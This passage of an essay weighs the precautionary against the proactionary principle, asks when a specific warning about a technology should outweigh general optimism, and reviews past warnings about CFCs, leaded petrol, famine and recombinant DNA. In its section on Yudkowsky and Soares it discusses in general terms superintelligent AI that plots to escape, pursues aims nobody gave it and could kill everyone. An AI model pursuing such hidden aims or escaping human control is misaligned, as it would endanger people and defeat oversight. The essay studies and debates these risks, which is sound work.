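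A repeated bet shows why ruin differs from other losses. Suppose a bet doubles a gambler's money 99 times out of 100 and takes all of it the other time. Each round multiplies her expected wealth by 1.98, so if she wants to maximize it, she should never stop. But she has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds, and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Her expected wealth keeps rising because she would hold an enormous sum in the unlikely case that she survived.

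Suppose instead that the bad outcome takes 90% of her money. Over 100 rounds she can expect to suffer this about once and to double her money about 99 times, so she will almost certainly end up vastly richer. She can recover from a 90% loss because she still has money to bet. Humanity is like a single gambler, because no other civilisation's winnings can make up for its ruin.

Taleb and his co-authors give the example of a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin. Taking it once may seem reasonable, but the chance of survival is about 37% after 10,000 such risks and less than 1% after 50,000. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

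That conclusion is too strong. Ruin becomes inevitable only if people keep taking the risk and it does not shrink fast enough, as the calculations about Bostrom's urn showed. Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so any nonzero probability of it outweighs every possible benefit. But banning a technology might also leave humanity exposed to another fatal danger. Even if the chance of that were one in a trillion, the ban's expected harm would be infinite too, and Sunstein's problem would return. They avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, such as natural variations of a kind that life has survived for three billion years, but someone must then decide which small probabilities to ignore.

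They apply the principle to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power on a small scale. A reactor accident can do great damage, but scientists have studied the dangers closely and the damage is mostly local. Modified crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody can separate them afterward. By 2014, modified varieties made up almost 90% of American maize and 94% of soybeans. They answer the objection that farmers have always altered plants by arguing that traditional breeding is slow and local, so harmful varieties usually die out before they spread everywhere.

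I find this application unconvincing, because a gene can spread worldwide without ruining the world. The co-authors think scientists can tell that a risk is systemic without knowing exactly how it would cause harm. That may be true, but a government that gave up golden rice for this reason would be accepting a known harm to avoid one that nobody had described in detail.

Their better point is that doubt about climate models can strengthen the case for acting, though people who distrust the models often conclude that there is less reason to act. If the models are unreliable, the outcome could be worse than they predict as well as better. Harm often grows faster than its cause, as a fall from ten metres is much more than ten times as bad as a fall from one, so an error in the bad direction could add more harm than an equal error in the good direction would remove.

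### More's proactionary principle

Max More set out his alternative to the precautionary principle in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). He calls people's freedom to innovate "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity", and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. He argues that regulators should consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms.

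Several of his more specific rules concern which dangers to deal with first. Triage puts known and proven threats before hypothetical ones, and he also gives irreversible or persistent impacts priority over transient ones. Symmetrical treatment means judging natural and technological risks on the same basis, since a chemical has the same effects whether it comes from a plant or a factory. More would allow restrictions when a harm is both severe and significantly probable, provided they are proportionate and regulators reconsider them later.

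Max More tells regulators to choose the measure with the highest expected value, but also to favour acting on more certain threats. These priorities can conflict. Suppose a government can either prevent 50,000 certain deaths from a natural disease or remove a 10% chance that a new technology will kill a million people. Removing that chance saves 100,000 lives on average, so it has the higher expected value, but the disease is the more certain threat. Expected value already takes the technology's lower probability of harm into account, so favouring certainty as well counts that probability twice.

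In his revised draft of *The Proactionary Principle*, circulated in November 2005, More ranks immediate threats above distant ones and known threats above hypothetical ones, and he mentions irreversibility last. Extinction caused by a future technology would be irreversible, but it is also distant and hypothetical, so anyone who applied the list in order would postpone the dangers that worried Jonas. The draft also adds a rule that people should make their own trade-offs whenever feasible, which is easier with a drug than with something that spreads to everyone.

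Max More makes six complaints against the precautionary principle. He thinks its supporters imagine the worst about technology while assuming that holding back will do no harm. In his view, they also pay too little attention to known dangers such as infection and hunger, forget that regulation can damage health by making people poorer, and ignore the benefits of technology. He also objects that they put the burden of proof on innovators and abandon the common law approach, under which people are liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He writes that if earlier generations had applied the principle widely, there would be no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

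More quotes one version of the precautionary principle that demands proof that a technology will do no harm, and most of these complaints are fair against it. They are much weaker against the Rio Declaration's version, which he also quotes, because it calls only for cost-effective measures. His argument from common law is more distinctive. Liability lets people try new things and makes them pay for the damage. But it works only if the victims can identify who harmed them and that person can afford to compensate them, so it offers no protection against a disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

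### Fuller and learning by doing

Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology (the study of how societies produce knowledge), developed More's idea into a political programme. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he compares precaution to a doctor's promise to do no harm, and his own view to "No pain, no gain". He says proactionary thinkers look for ways to compensate people for losses that precautionary thinkers see as irreversible. He would make the proactionary principle the general rule for innovation and allow precaution as an exception that its supporters would have to argue for. He describes this as roughly the reverse of European law.

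Fuller doesn't want to leave everything to companies. As Holbrook and Briggle describe his programme, a reformed welfare state would reward people for taking risks and protect them from the consequences. This is more attractive than telling victims that some harm comes with progress. But a state can compensate people only for losses that money can make up for, and only if the state survives.

He also argues that no laboratory experiment or computer simulation can replace what people learn by using a technology in the world. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, makes a similar case in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*. Early critics of cars worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, but the worst effects, such as pollution and traffic, appeared only once cars were common. Kelly would try new technologies at once, monitor them for as long as they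 exist and repair any harm quickly. He would find better uses for harmful technologies rather than ban them. For instance, DDT could protect homes against malaria instead of being sprayed on crops.

Taleb and his co-authors agree with Kelly that experiments can't reveal everything a technology will do in a complex world, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If a harm appears only once a technology is everywhere, people who learn by using the technology will discover the harm too late to stop it. Kelly's method worked tolerably well for cars because people could clean up the exhaust, but it would be a terrible way to test an organism that spreads by itself.

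### A bacterium for maize

Holbrook and Briggle think that More exaggerates the difference between the principles, since nobody wants to release unknown chemicals without any testing or to stop all industry. They place the two principles on one scale of how much people should know before acting. They also think people often choose a principle to suit their other values. For example, the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, is cautious about fracking for gas but enthusiastic about wind and solar power.

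An imaginary case shows how far the agreement goes. A company has engineered a soil bacterium that supplies maize with nitrogen. With it, farmers who can't afford fertiliser would grow enough extra food to save 20,000 lives a year. But the bacterium spreads by itself, and nobody could remove it. Some ecologists fear it would displace microbes that other crops need and cause a famine that kills 50 million people. In three years the company could develop a safer strain that dies unless farmers feed it an additive.

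Waiting for the safer strain would lead to 60,000 deaths. If the ecologists could estimate the probability of famine, a government could compare the two dangers under either principle. Waiting would save lives on average if the probability were above 60,000 ÷ 50 million, or about 1 in 830. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving more weight to worse outcomes even when people know the probabilities, which would justify waiting at a somewhat lower probability. Taleb and his co-authors would refuse the self-spreading strain at any probability if they judged that it could ruin the world's food supply.

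Suppose instead that nobody can estimate the probability, but the government can afford to give the farmers fertiliser for three years. Gardiner's conditions hold if the ecologists' fear is realistic, because the farmers would gain little from having the bacterium immediately. The plan also passes Steel's test, since it prevents the famine without leaving anyone hungry. It could also be acceptable to More, who wants regulators to consider every reasonable alternative, because it protects people from a known danger while the company keeps working.

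The agreement ends if the government can't afford fertiliser and the safer strain turns out to be impossible. Gardiner's rule no longer applies, because people care a great deal about 20,000 lives a year. The result of Steel's method depends heavily on the safety target. Max More would put hunger first and allow the release unless the ecologists could show that famine was significantly probable. Under the Wingspread rule, the company would have to show that the bacterium was safe before releasing it. If neither side can prove its case, whether the bacterium is released depends on who has the burden of proof.

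Holbrook and Briggle would rather people discuss the "burden of risk": who should pay to reduce the uncertainty, who would suffer each kind of harm, and who would have to limit the damage. In this case the company could pay for the trials, but farmers who grew no maize would share the danger without getting the extra food, which is a good reason to give them a say. The government would still have to decide whether the ecologists had described a real danger or only a possible one, and neither principle includes a test for this.

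## When a specific warning should outweigh general optimism

People who take the selective stance promise to support technology except where someone has made a good case against it, so they need a way to tell a real danger from a merely possible one. If their standard is too strict, they will dismiss a true warning, and if it is too loose, they will oppose most new inventions, as the people they criticise do.

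### Why Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception

Yudkowsky learned to distrust warnings when he was young. His father used to say that under the modern system, cars would have been outlawed to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which Jerry Pournelle answered predictions that the world was running out of resources and would soon face massive famines.

Yudkowsky accepted the argument about nanotechnology despite this distrust because it concerned one technology and what people could do with it. Optimists talked of defensive walls made of a diamond-like material, and he pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. Until then he had thought that technology could kill individual people but not end the human future.

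In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call themselves more "gung-ho" than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, biotechnology, new drugs and even nanotechnology. They also think they worry somewhat less than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate change forecasts.

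They make an exception for superintelligent AI because of the scope of the harm, and also because other technologies do not think for themselves, plot to escape or build still more powerful technology. Their argument has four steps. Researchers are trying to build AI far smarter than any human, and at some point they will probably succeed. Current methods give people very little power to choose such an AI's goals, and most of the goals it might have would be bad for people. A critic can dispute any of these steps, which is impossible with a general unease about machines.

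### Caplan's presumption against disaster

In *What, Me Worry?* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan doubts all predictions of disaster, including those about global warming, overpopulation, terrorism and the hyperinflation that some of his fellow libertarians expect. He admits that he doesn't know enough to reject each prediction on its merits, but he rejects them because people would be "back in the Stone Age, or plain extinct" if such fears came true at all often. Some people reply that modern conditions are too different for the past to be a guide. Caplan answers that someone could have said the same when farming began and when industry began, and would have been wrong both times.

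In Econlib (2007), he calls this a "defeasible presumption", meaning evidence could overturn it, though he thinks it reasonable to expect that evidence to be overwhelming. In a 2016 Econlib post, he describes how he would estimate the chance of a particular disaster. He would start from the low base rate of disasters, then ask how long things have gone well with the supposed threat present and how long people have been predicting doom from it. A new alarm about industry would deserve more attention if people had been content with industry until ten years ago than if they had complained about it since 1750.

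A reader of that post replied that until perhaps ten generations ago, nobody had the means to wreck the whole world. Most of humanity's apparent lucky escapes therefore required no luck, and we can learn little from the long record about the short period since then.

A rule can also be almost always right and still be useless. In *Rock is Strong*, the blogger thezvi retells Scott Alexander's story of a security guard at a pillow shop who notices that every noise he investigates turns out to be the wind. If he stops investigating and assumes every noise is the wind, he will probably be right for his whole career, but he will also assume it on the night of a burglary. Caplan avoids this problem only if he can say what evidence would count as overwhelming.

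### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen sets AI warnings aside for a different reason. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology, just as no one at the start of printing had any real idea of what it would change, for good or ill. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely, including human extinction. He also distrusts long chains of reasoning about the future. Describing how a society is destroyed is easier than describing how a new one would hold together, he argues, so people who keep debating the future grow more pessimistic. He still supports research to make AI safer and has funded some of it.

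Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, criticizes the fallacy of arguing that since nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagines astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what the aliens wanted, but that would be a poor reason to assume they were harmless.

Alexander then looks for a better argument in Cowen's essay. Perhaps Cowen means that no major invention has ever killed everyone, so the base rate is close to zero. Alexander answers that more intelligent species have replaced their ancestors about a dozen times in human evolution, and counting those cases gives a rate close to 100%. (It is doubtful that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, but his point is that the rate depends on the cases chosen.) Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is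 only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. By that method, anyone could lower the estimated risk from the starship by listing more things the aliens might want, such as to hand out gingerbread.

Alexander is right that ignorance does not make a danger improbable. But he also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and this has the same fault as counting scenarios. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a ball can't give 50% each to red, blue and green. Ignorance therefore doesn't support a high figure for extinction either. Alexander's own estimate of 33% has to rest on particular arguments about AI, and a sceptic should examine those arguments.

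A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen* points out that engineers can tell that a particular reactor design might melt down, even if nobody can foresee the technology's long-term effects. Cowen's examples of fire and printing concern long-term effects, while a warning with a stated mechanism is more like the engineers' judgement. The comparison is imperfect because nobody yet has a superintelligence design to inspect.

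Alexander barely addresses another of Cowen's arguments in his reply. Cowen thinks that the relative calm of recent decades is ending whatever people do about AI, so they cannot choose to keep things as they are. He also sees no prospect of international cooperation, and in March 2026 he was still arguing in The Free Press that America's enemies would not slow down. These are reasons to doubt that caution would work, but someone could accept them and still believe that the danger is large.

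### How far a warning should change the odds

Caplan's presumption and a specific warning can both enter the same calculation. Suppose that 1 technology in 1,000 is catastrophic, and that critics raise a specific warning about 60% of the catastrophic ones and 5% of the others. Among 100,000 technologies the numbers would be:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 60 | 40 |
| Not catastrophic | 4,995 | 94,905 |

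Of the 5,055 warnings, 60 are true, so a technology with a warning has about a 1.2% chance of being catastrophic, compared with 0.1% for technologies overall. Almost 99% of the warnings are false alarms, as Caplan would expect, but a technology with a warning is still about 28 times as likely to be catastrophic as one without.

Suppose researchers then investigate further, using a test that detects 90% of the catastrophic technologies and wrongly flags 0.9% of the rest. A positive result is therefore 100 times as likely for a catastrophic technology as for a harmless one. Among the technologies with warnings, the test flags 54 catastrophic ones and about 45 harmless ones, so the chance of catastrophe after a positive result is about 55%. General optimism justifies a low initial estimate of the danger, but strong evidence can raise that estimate substantially, even if most technologies turn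 out well.

All these inputs are invented. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes a critic who makes the same complaint about the probabilities in arguments about AI risk, calling them "literally just made up". The result depends heavily on the inputs. If critics warned about half of the harmless technologies instead of 5%, a warning would raise the chance only from 0.1% to 0.12%, and a positive test would then raise it to about 11%. Caplan's question about how often people warn of doom therefore matters.

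A single false alarm in the past is not enough reason to dismiss a specific warning. In 2024 Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten that people dismiss AI risk by recalling that others once panicked about coffee. To conclude anything from the coffee panic, they would need to know how common false panics are compared with dangers that people ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. He doubts that anyone has established this or could.

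The factor of 100 is just as easy to misuse. If ten experts hold the same opinion because they read the same book, a forecaster who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will become far too confident.

### How the size of the harm changes the decision

Suppose the technology would save 500,000 lives a year, and that a three-year delay would let its makers find and remove any catastrophic fault. The delay leads to 1.5 million deaths. The expected deaths from going ahead immediately depend on both the evidence and the size of the catastrophe:

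| Chance of catastrophe | If it would kill 10 million | If it would kill 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2%, after a warning | about 119,000 | about 95 million |
| 55%, after a positive test | about 5.5 million | about 4.4 billion |

If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the government should go ahead if it has only a warning, but wait if a test comes back positive. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the government should wait even if it has only a warning.

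But the same method would then delay every technology. Even without a warning, the chance is 40 in 94,945, or about 0.04%. With eight billion lives at stake, that means 3.4 million expected deaths. The starting figure is the problem, because technologies that could kill everyone are presumably much rarer than those that could kill 10 million. If only one in a million could cause extinction, a warning would raise the chance to 12 in a million and the expected deaths to about 96,000, so the government should go ahead. A positive test would raise the expected deaths to about 9.6 million, so the government should wait. A critic who predicts extinction therefore needs evidence both that something could go wrong and that the harm would be that large.

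The philosopher Chappell (2026) argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions, though he leaves open what the precautions should be. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) criticizes a similar earlier argument of his as "the nontrivial probability gambit". There is a real danger that people will choose 1% because it sounds modest, then rely on the size of the harm to justify their conclusion.

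Expected-value calculations stop working when the probabilities are very small. In a complaint quoted on Slate Star Codex, a donation to an AI safety charity saves 10^35 expected lives if it reduces the danger by one part in 10^17, and practically none if the reduction is much smaller, but nobody could tell which is the case. Alexander acknowledges that multiplying ever smaller chances by ever larger harms leads to absurd conclusions, and that nobody has a good theory of where to stop. Someone who estimates the chance of a disaster at 1% should at least be able to explain why it isn't one in a million.

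### Five tests for a warning

These calculations suggest four tests for a warning. How likely the warning is to be right depends on whether it states a mechanism and whether evidence could count against it. How likely it must be to justify a delay depends on the scope of the harm and whether people could reverse it. A fifth test is whether the people who bear the risk consented to it, since expected value doesn't account for who they are.

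The warning about superintelligent AI is fairly strong. A weak warning is that video games could draw people so far into virtual lives that they stop having children. Smith (2025) uses this example in *My thoughts on AI safety* to show how easy such fears are to invent.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) holds up the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein as a model for describing a danger's mechanism. They told President Roosevelt which materials would undergo fission, how a runaway reaction would lead to an explosion and what American institutions should do. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a mechanism, but there is less agreement about it. It includes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The reviewer in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, who is herself worried about superintelligence, calls this probably the most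 controversial premise among people who share her worry.

Nielsen thinks the test is partly unfair to this warning. If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, and anyone who knows of one has good reason not to publish it. That is a good reason to leave out some detail about the final disaster, but not about the earlier steps, such as why training would give an AI the wrong aims. The video-game warning is much weaker because it doesn't explain why everyone would prefer games to children, or why families who kept having children wouldn't make up a growing share of the population.

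The AI warning does worse on evidence. In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) complains that defenders of the warning can dismiss any comparison with the past by saying that a superintelligence would be more capable than whatever the critic mentions. No observation could then count against them. This is a good objection to how some people argue, but several steps in the warning can be observed. AgentMa wrote in May 2026 that current systems showed no self-improvement, and AI has since taken on a growing share of research at the companies that build it. Researchers can also check whether trained systems pursue aims that nobody gave them. People who would treat bad results as confirmation should say in advance which good results would reassure them.

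Bets are of limited help in judging a specific warning. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of doom is 50%, or about 35% if he could earn 2% a year above inflation on the $100. But if the world does end, the money is worth something to him only if he has spent it first, and $100 is too little to reveal much about either man's beliefs.

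Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that others could invest in. Yglesias says their advice to him was mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. That success shows that they foresaw how important AI would become, which is one step of their argument, but it can't show whether AI will kill anyone. The video-game warning is easy to test, since researchers could compare players with non-players by how many children they have.

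The two warnings differ more clearly on the remaining tests. A hostile superintelligence could kill everyone, including people who never used it, and nobody could undo that. A fall in births would take generations to threaten the species, and governments would notice in time to respond. Adults also choose the games they play, while almost nobody has had a say in whether companies build superintelligence.

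Lack of consent would be too strict a test by itself, since it would also rule out driving, which puts people at risk without their consent. A warning should also explain how the harm would happen, no matter how vast the harm's scope. Otherwise, the most extravagant warning would always be given the most weight.

### Whether a clever person could make a case against anything

Critics of the selective stance reply that clever people can make a detailed case for any disaster. Smith points out that even universal literacy and lower child mortality may have started humanity dwindling away. Adding detail can also make a story more persuasive but less probable. If a disaster requires four steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all four is about 41%, and it falls to about 6% if each step has a 50% chance.

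Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review by Neil Chilson, calls the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares a "daisy chain of thought experiments". Chilson objects that they define intelligence as the ability both to predict the world and to steer it, which builds their conclusion into the definition. He is right that prediction need not involve steering, since an economist can understand a market without directing it. But companies deliberately train AI systems to carry out long tasks, so people are adding the ability to steer, however intelligence is defined.

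Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody should judge a danger by counting stories. Even if someone wrote hundreds of stories in which exactly eight whales exist two centuries from now, all of them purple, the prediction would still be absurd. It is so narrow that it would come true only if something powerful worked to bring it about. They think a good future with superintelligent AI is narrow in the same way. But AI developers are trying to build systems that treat people well, while nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales, so the comparison works only if the developers' methods are as poor as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

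The researcher Ben Garfinkel, posting as bgarfinkel, observes that people who worry about existential risk tend to worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. Suppose that ten dangers each seem 10% likely at first. If that figure is sound, research will on average dismiss nine of them and confirm one. An eleventh 10% danger that nobody has managed to analyse stays at 10%, above the nine dismissed. The 10% may still be correct, but the danger ranks high because of a lack of research rather than new evidence. This is a good reason to fund research on such a danger before concluding much from it.

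### Whether the exceptions swallow the rule

Caplan asks people who are "selectively morbid" why the dangers they fear are so much more compelling than the ones they ignore. Some fear industry, while others fear population growth, computers, nuclear physics or immigration. If twenty groups could each veto a different 5% of technologies, none would be left.

The tests are a partial answer, because they apply equally to every feared technology and don't let fear alone serve as a veto. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their worries about AI extend to very few other things. But people will disagree about how well a warning does on each test, and those who already fear a technology will tend to judge warnings about it too leniently. Caplan's challenge is therefore useful even to someone who rejects his general scepticism. Anyone who wants an exception for AI should be able to explain why the same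 reasoning doesn't also rule out, say, genetic engineering.

A single exception could also be so large that little remains of the rule. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI with pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but most later progress depended on it. The post predicts that AI able to replace human labour will raise economic growth at least tenfold and drive most innovation, so people who support every technology except AI will in effect oppose progress. One commenter expected growth of more than 5% a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027, because firms would still be adapting existing systems to robots and other uses. The post's writer was very sceptical of that.

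If the comparison with electricity is right, making an exception for this technology means losing more of its benefits, but the danger is just as likely. In the earlier example, a three-year delay led to 1.5 million deaths, so it was worthwhile if the chance of extinction was above about 0.02%. If the technology were ten times as beneficial, the delay would lead to 15 million deaths, and the chance would have to be above about 0.2%. That is still far below the estimates of people who take the warning seriously. A permanent ban would need a much stronger case than a three-year delay.

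## How past warnings about technology turned out

Nobody knows how often specific warnings about technology have been right. No complete list exists, and people who make partial lists tend to choose cases that support what they already believe. The best-documented cases can still show what people lost by heeding or ignoring a warning, and how they might have judged the warning at the time.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

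In 1928 the American engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators. Earlier refrigerants, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, poisoned people when they leaked. CFCs were far less toxic, didn't burn and reacted with almost nothing, so manufacturers later put them in spray cans too.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the stability of CFCs was dangerous. Nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms. It then loses that atom to a free oxygen atom and can repeat the process thousands of times. Ultraviolet radiation from the sun causes skin cancer, and ozone absorbs much of it, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more cancer.

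Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would stay in the air for 40 to 150 years. Even if emissions stopped growing, the amount in the air would eventually reach 10 to 30 times its level at the time. CFCs also take years to rise to the ozone layer, so the damage there would keep increasing for a while after emissions stopped, even if governments acted as soon as they saw it.

Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone when Molina and Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy it. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) names man-made chemicals as its primary cause. Molina and Rowland were right about the chemicals and the kind of harm, but they did not predict that the worst loss would occur over Antarctica.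 They had considered only reactions between gases, and the hole forms because of reactions on particles in cold polar clouds.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which phases out these chemicals, in September 1987. Every country has since ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) estimates what the treaty prevented by simulating a world in which nobody regulated the chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. That world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. The later figures probably overstate the treaty's benefit, because governments would hardly have waited eighty years to act. But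 the chemicals last so long that a late response would still have left decades of damage.

The ozone layer is now recovering. In a 2022 assessment, scientists expected it to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from these exempt uses are slowing the recovery.

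### Leaded petrol

In 1921, Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound stops petrol engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1924, five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference on whether to allow it.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust from leaded gasoline would poison the public so gradually that nearly every car would be using the fuel before anyone noticed. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, pointed out that inspectors could control conditions in a factory but not in a whole country. The companies selling it replied that nobody had shown any harm to the public and that the lead additive saved fuel.

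The Surgeon General appointed a committee on leaded petrol, which examined 252 men over about seven months. In 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might do harm and urged the government to keep investigating. The government didn't follow this advice, and for about forty years most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on industry money. Hardly anyone else was in a position to prove that leaded petrol was harmful, and Kehoe thought the companies should stop selling it only if somebody did.

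The United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruins catalytic converters, and banned it in road vehicles in 1996, seventy-one years after the conference. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by 2.6 points on average, or about 824 million points in total. The total is uncertain because they had to reconstruct past exposures and assume how much a given amount of lead lowers IQ, but even half of it would be an enormous loss. Refiners could have prevented knocking in other ways, for instance by adding alcohol.

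Henderson and Hamilton could reach their conclusion from existing science, because they knew that lead was poisonous and that cars would spread it wherever people lived. The committee's study was far too short to detect the slow poisoning that Henderson feared, so its failure to find any should not have reassured anyone.

### Ehrlich's famines and the bet with Simon

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency measures governments took. Famines killed several million people in that decade, far fewer than he predicted, and war and bad government caused many of those deaths. Farmers grew far more food, partly by planting new varieties of wheat and rice, and birth rates fell.

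Ehrlich's alarm may have contributed to the remedies by encouraging family planning, as his defenders can argue, but it didn't lead to the new wheat varieties. Those came from a breeding programme that Norman Borlaug joined in Mexico in 1944, and Indian farmers were already planting them when Ehrlich's book appeared.

Proposed remedies could also do serious harm. Ehrlich supported a plan to stop sending food aid to countries that seemed beyond help, including India. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised about eight million people, many under pressure or by force. Ehrlich was one of many who feared overpopulation, so he doesn't bear the whole blame, but the campaign shows how much damage a government can do when it believes disaster is certain. His case is weaker evidence about warnings against particular inventions, because he predicted that technology would fail to keep up with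 population, not that it would cause the harm.

Ehrlich's bet with Simon is less informative than its fame suggests. In October 1980, Ehrlich bet $1,000 that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over ten years. The price of the bundle fell by 36%, and Ehrlich paid (Pooley and Tupy, 2020, *Luck or insight?*). But *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) examined the prices of the same metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets, and by a wide margin. Metal prices rise and fall with wars and booms, and Simon was lucky to start in 1980, when prices were high. Pooley and Tupy re-examined the question using prices up to 2019.

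*Better lucky than good* treats the bet as a short sale, in which an investor sells something borrowed and profits if its price falls. A short seller can win for many reasons, so one win is weak evidence for any of them. Suppose that Simon would win 70% of ten-year bets if his theory were correct and 40% if Ehrlich's were. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should think Simon's is 64% likely after seeing him win once (0.7 ÷ 1.1).

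The metals also had little to do with famine. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon fifteen new bets on trends that included global temperature and carbon dioxide. Simon refused because the trends didn't measure human welfare directly. He would have lost the bets on temperature and carbon dioxide, but losing them would have been as weak a guide to food supplies as his earlier win was. The best evidence against Ehrlich's warning is that the famines didn't happen.

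### Recombinant DNA

Paul Berg and his colleagues were worried about their own work when they wrote the 1974 letter that Dyson criticised for ignoring the harm of delay. Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. In the letter, he and his colleagues urged the same caution in similar work everywhere.

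About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. They agreed to resume most of the experiments under precautions that matched the estimated danger. For riskier work they wanted secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed rules in 1976.

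Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe at NIH then tested the fear. They put DNA from a virus that infects mice into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. NIH relaxed its rules substantially in 1979 and exempted most experiments from them over the next few years. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, no recombinant DNA experiment had endangered public health.

James Watson, who discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. Critics like him can point to the absence of accidents both under the strict rules and in the decades after NIH relaxed them in 1979. The strict rules might have prevented accidents, so the later record is much better evidence that scientists had overestimated the danger of ordinary experiments. It is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, which the Asilomar meeting left aside.

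An exaggerated danger doesn't make the precautions worthless, because nobody in 1974 could have known the results of later tests. The most general restriction lasted only seven months, but the stricter rules obstructed some work for longer. In 1978 a Harvard group led by Walter Gilbert had to take its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England because the work required such high security. The company Genentech succeeded first by using synthetic DNA, to which the strictest rules didn't apply, so the rules probably didn't delay insulin for patients by much. They delayed research on tumour viruses more, and nobody has a good estimate of the effects of that delay.

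The best defence of Asilomar is that the scientists asked a question that experiments could answer, and NIH changed the rules as results came in. If NIH had kept its 1976 rules for thirty years, Watson's case against Asilomar would have been far stronger.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner tried to find out how often governments have regulated dangers that turned out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner wrote a later version, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), for the European Environment Agency.

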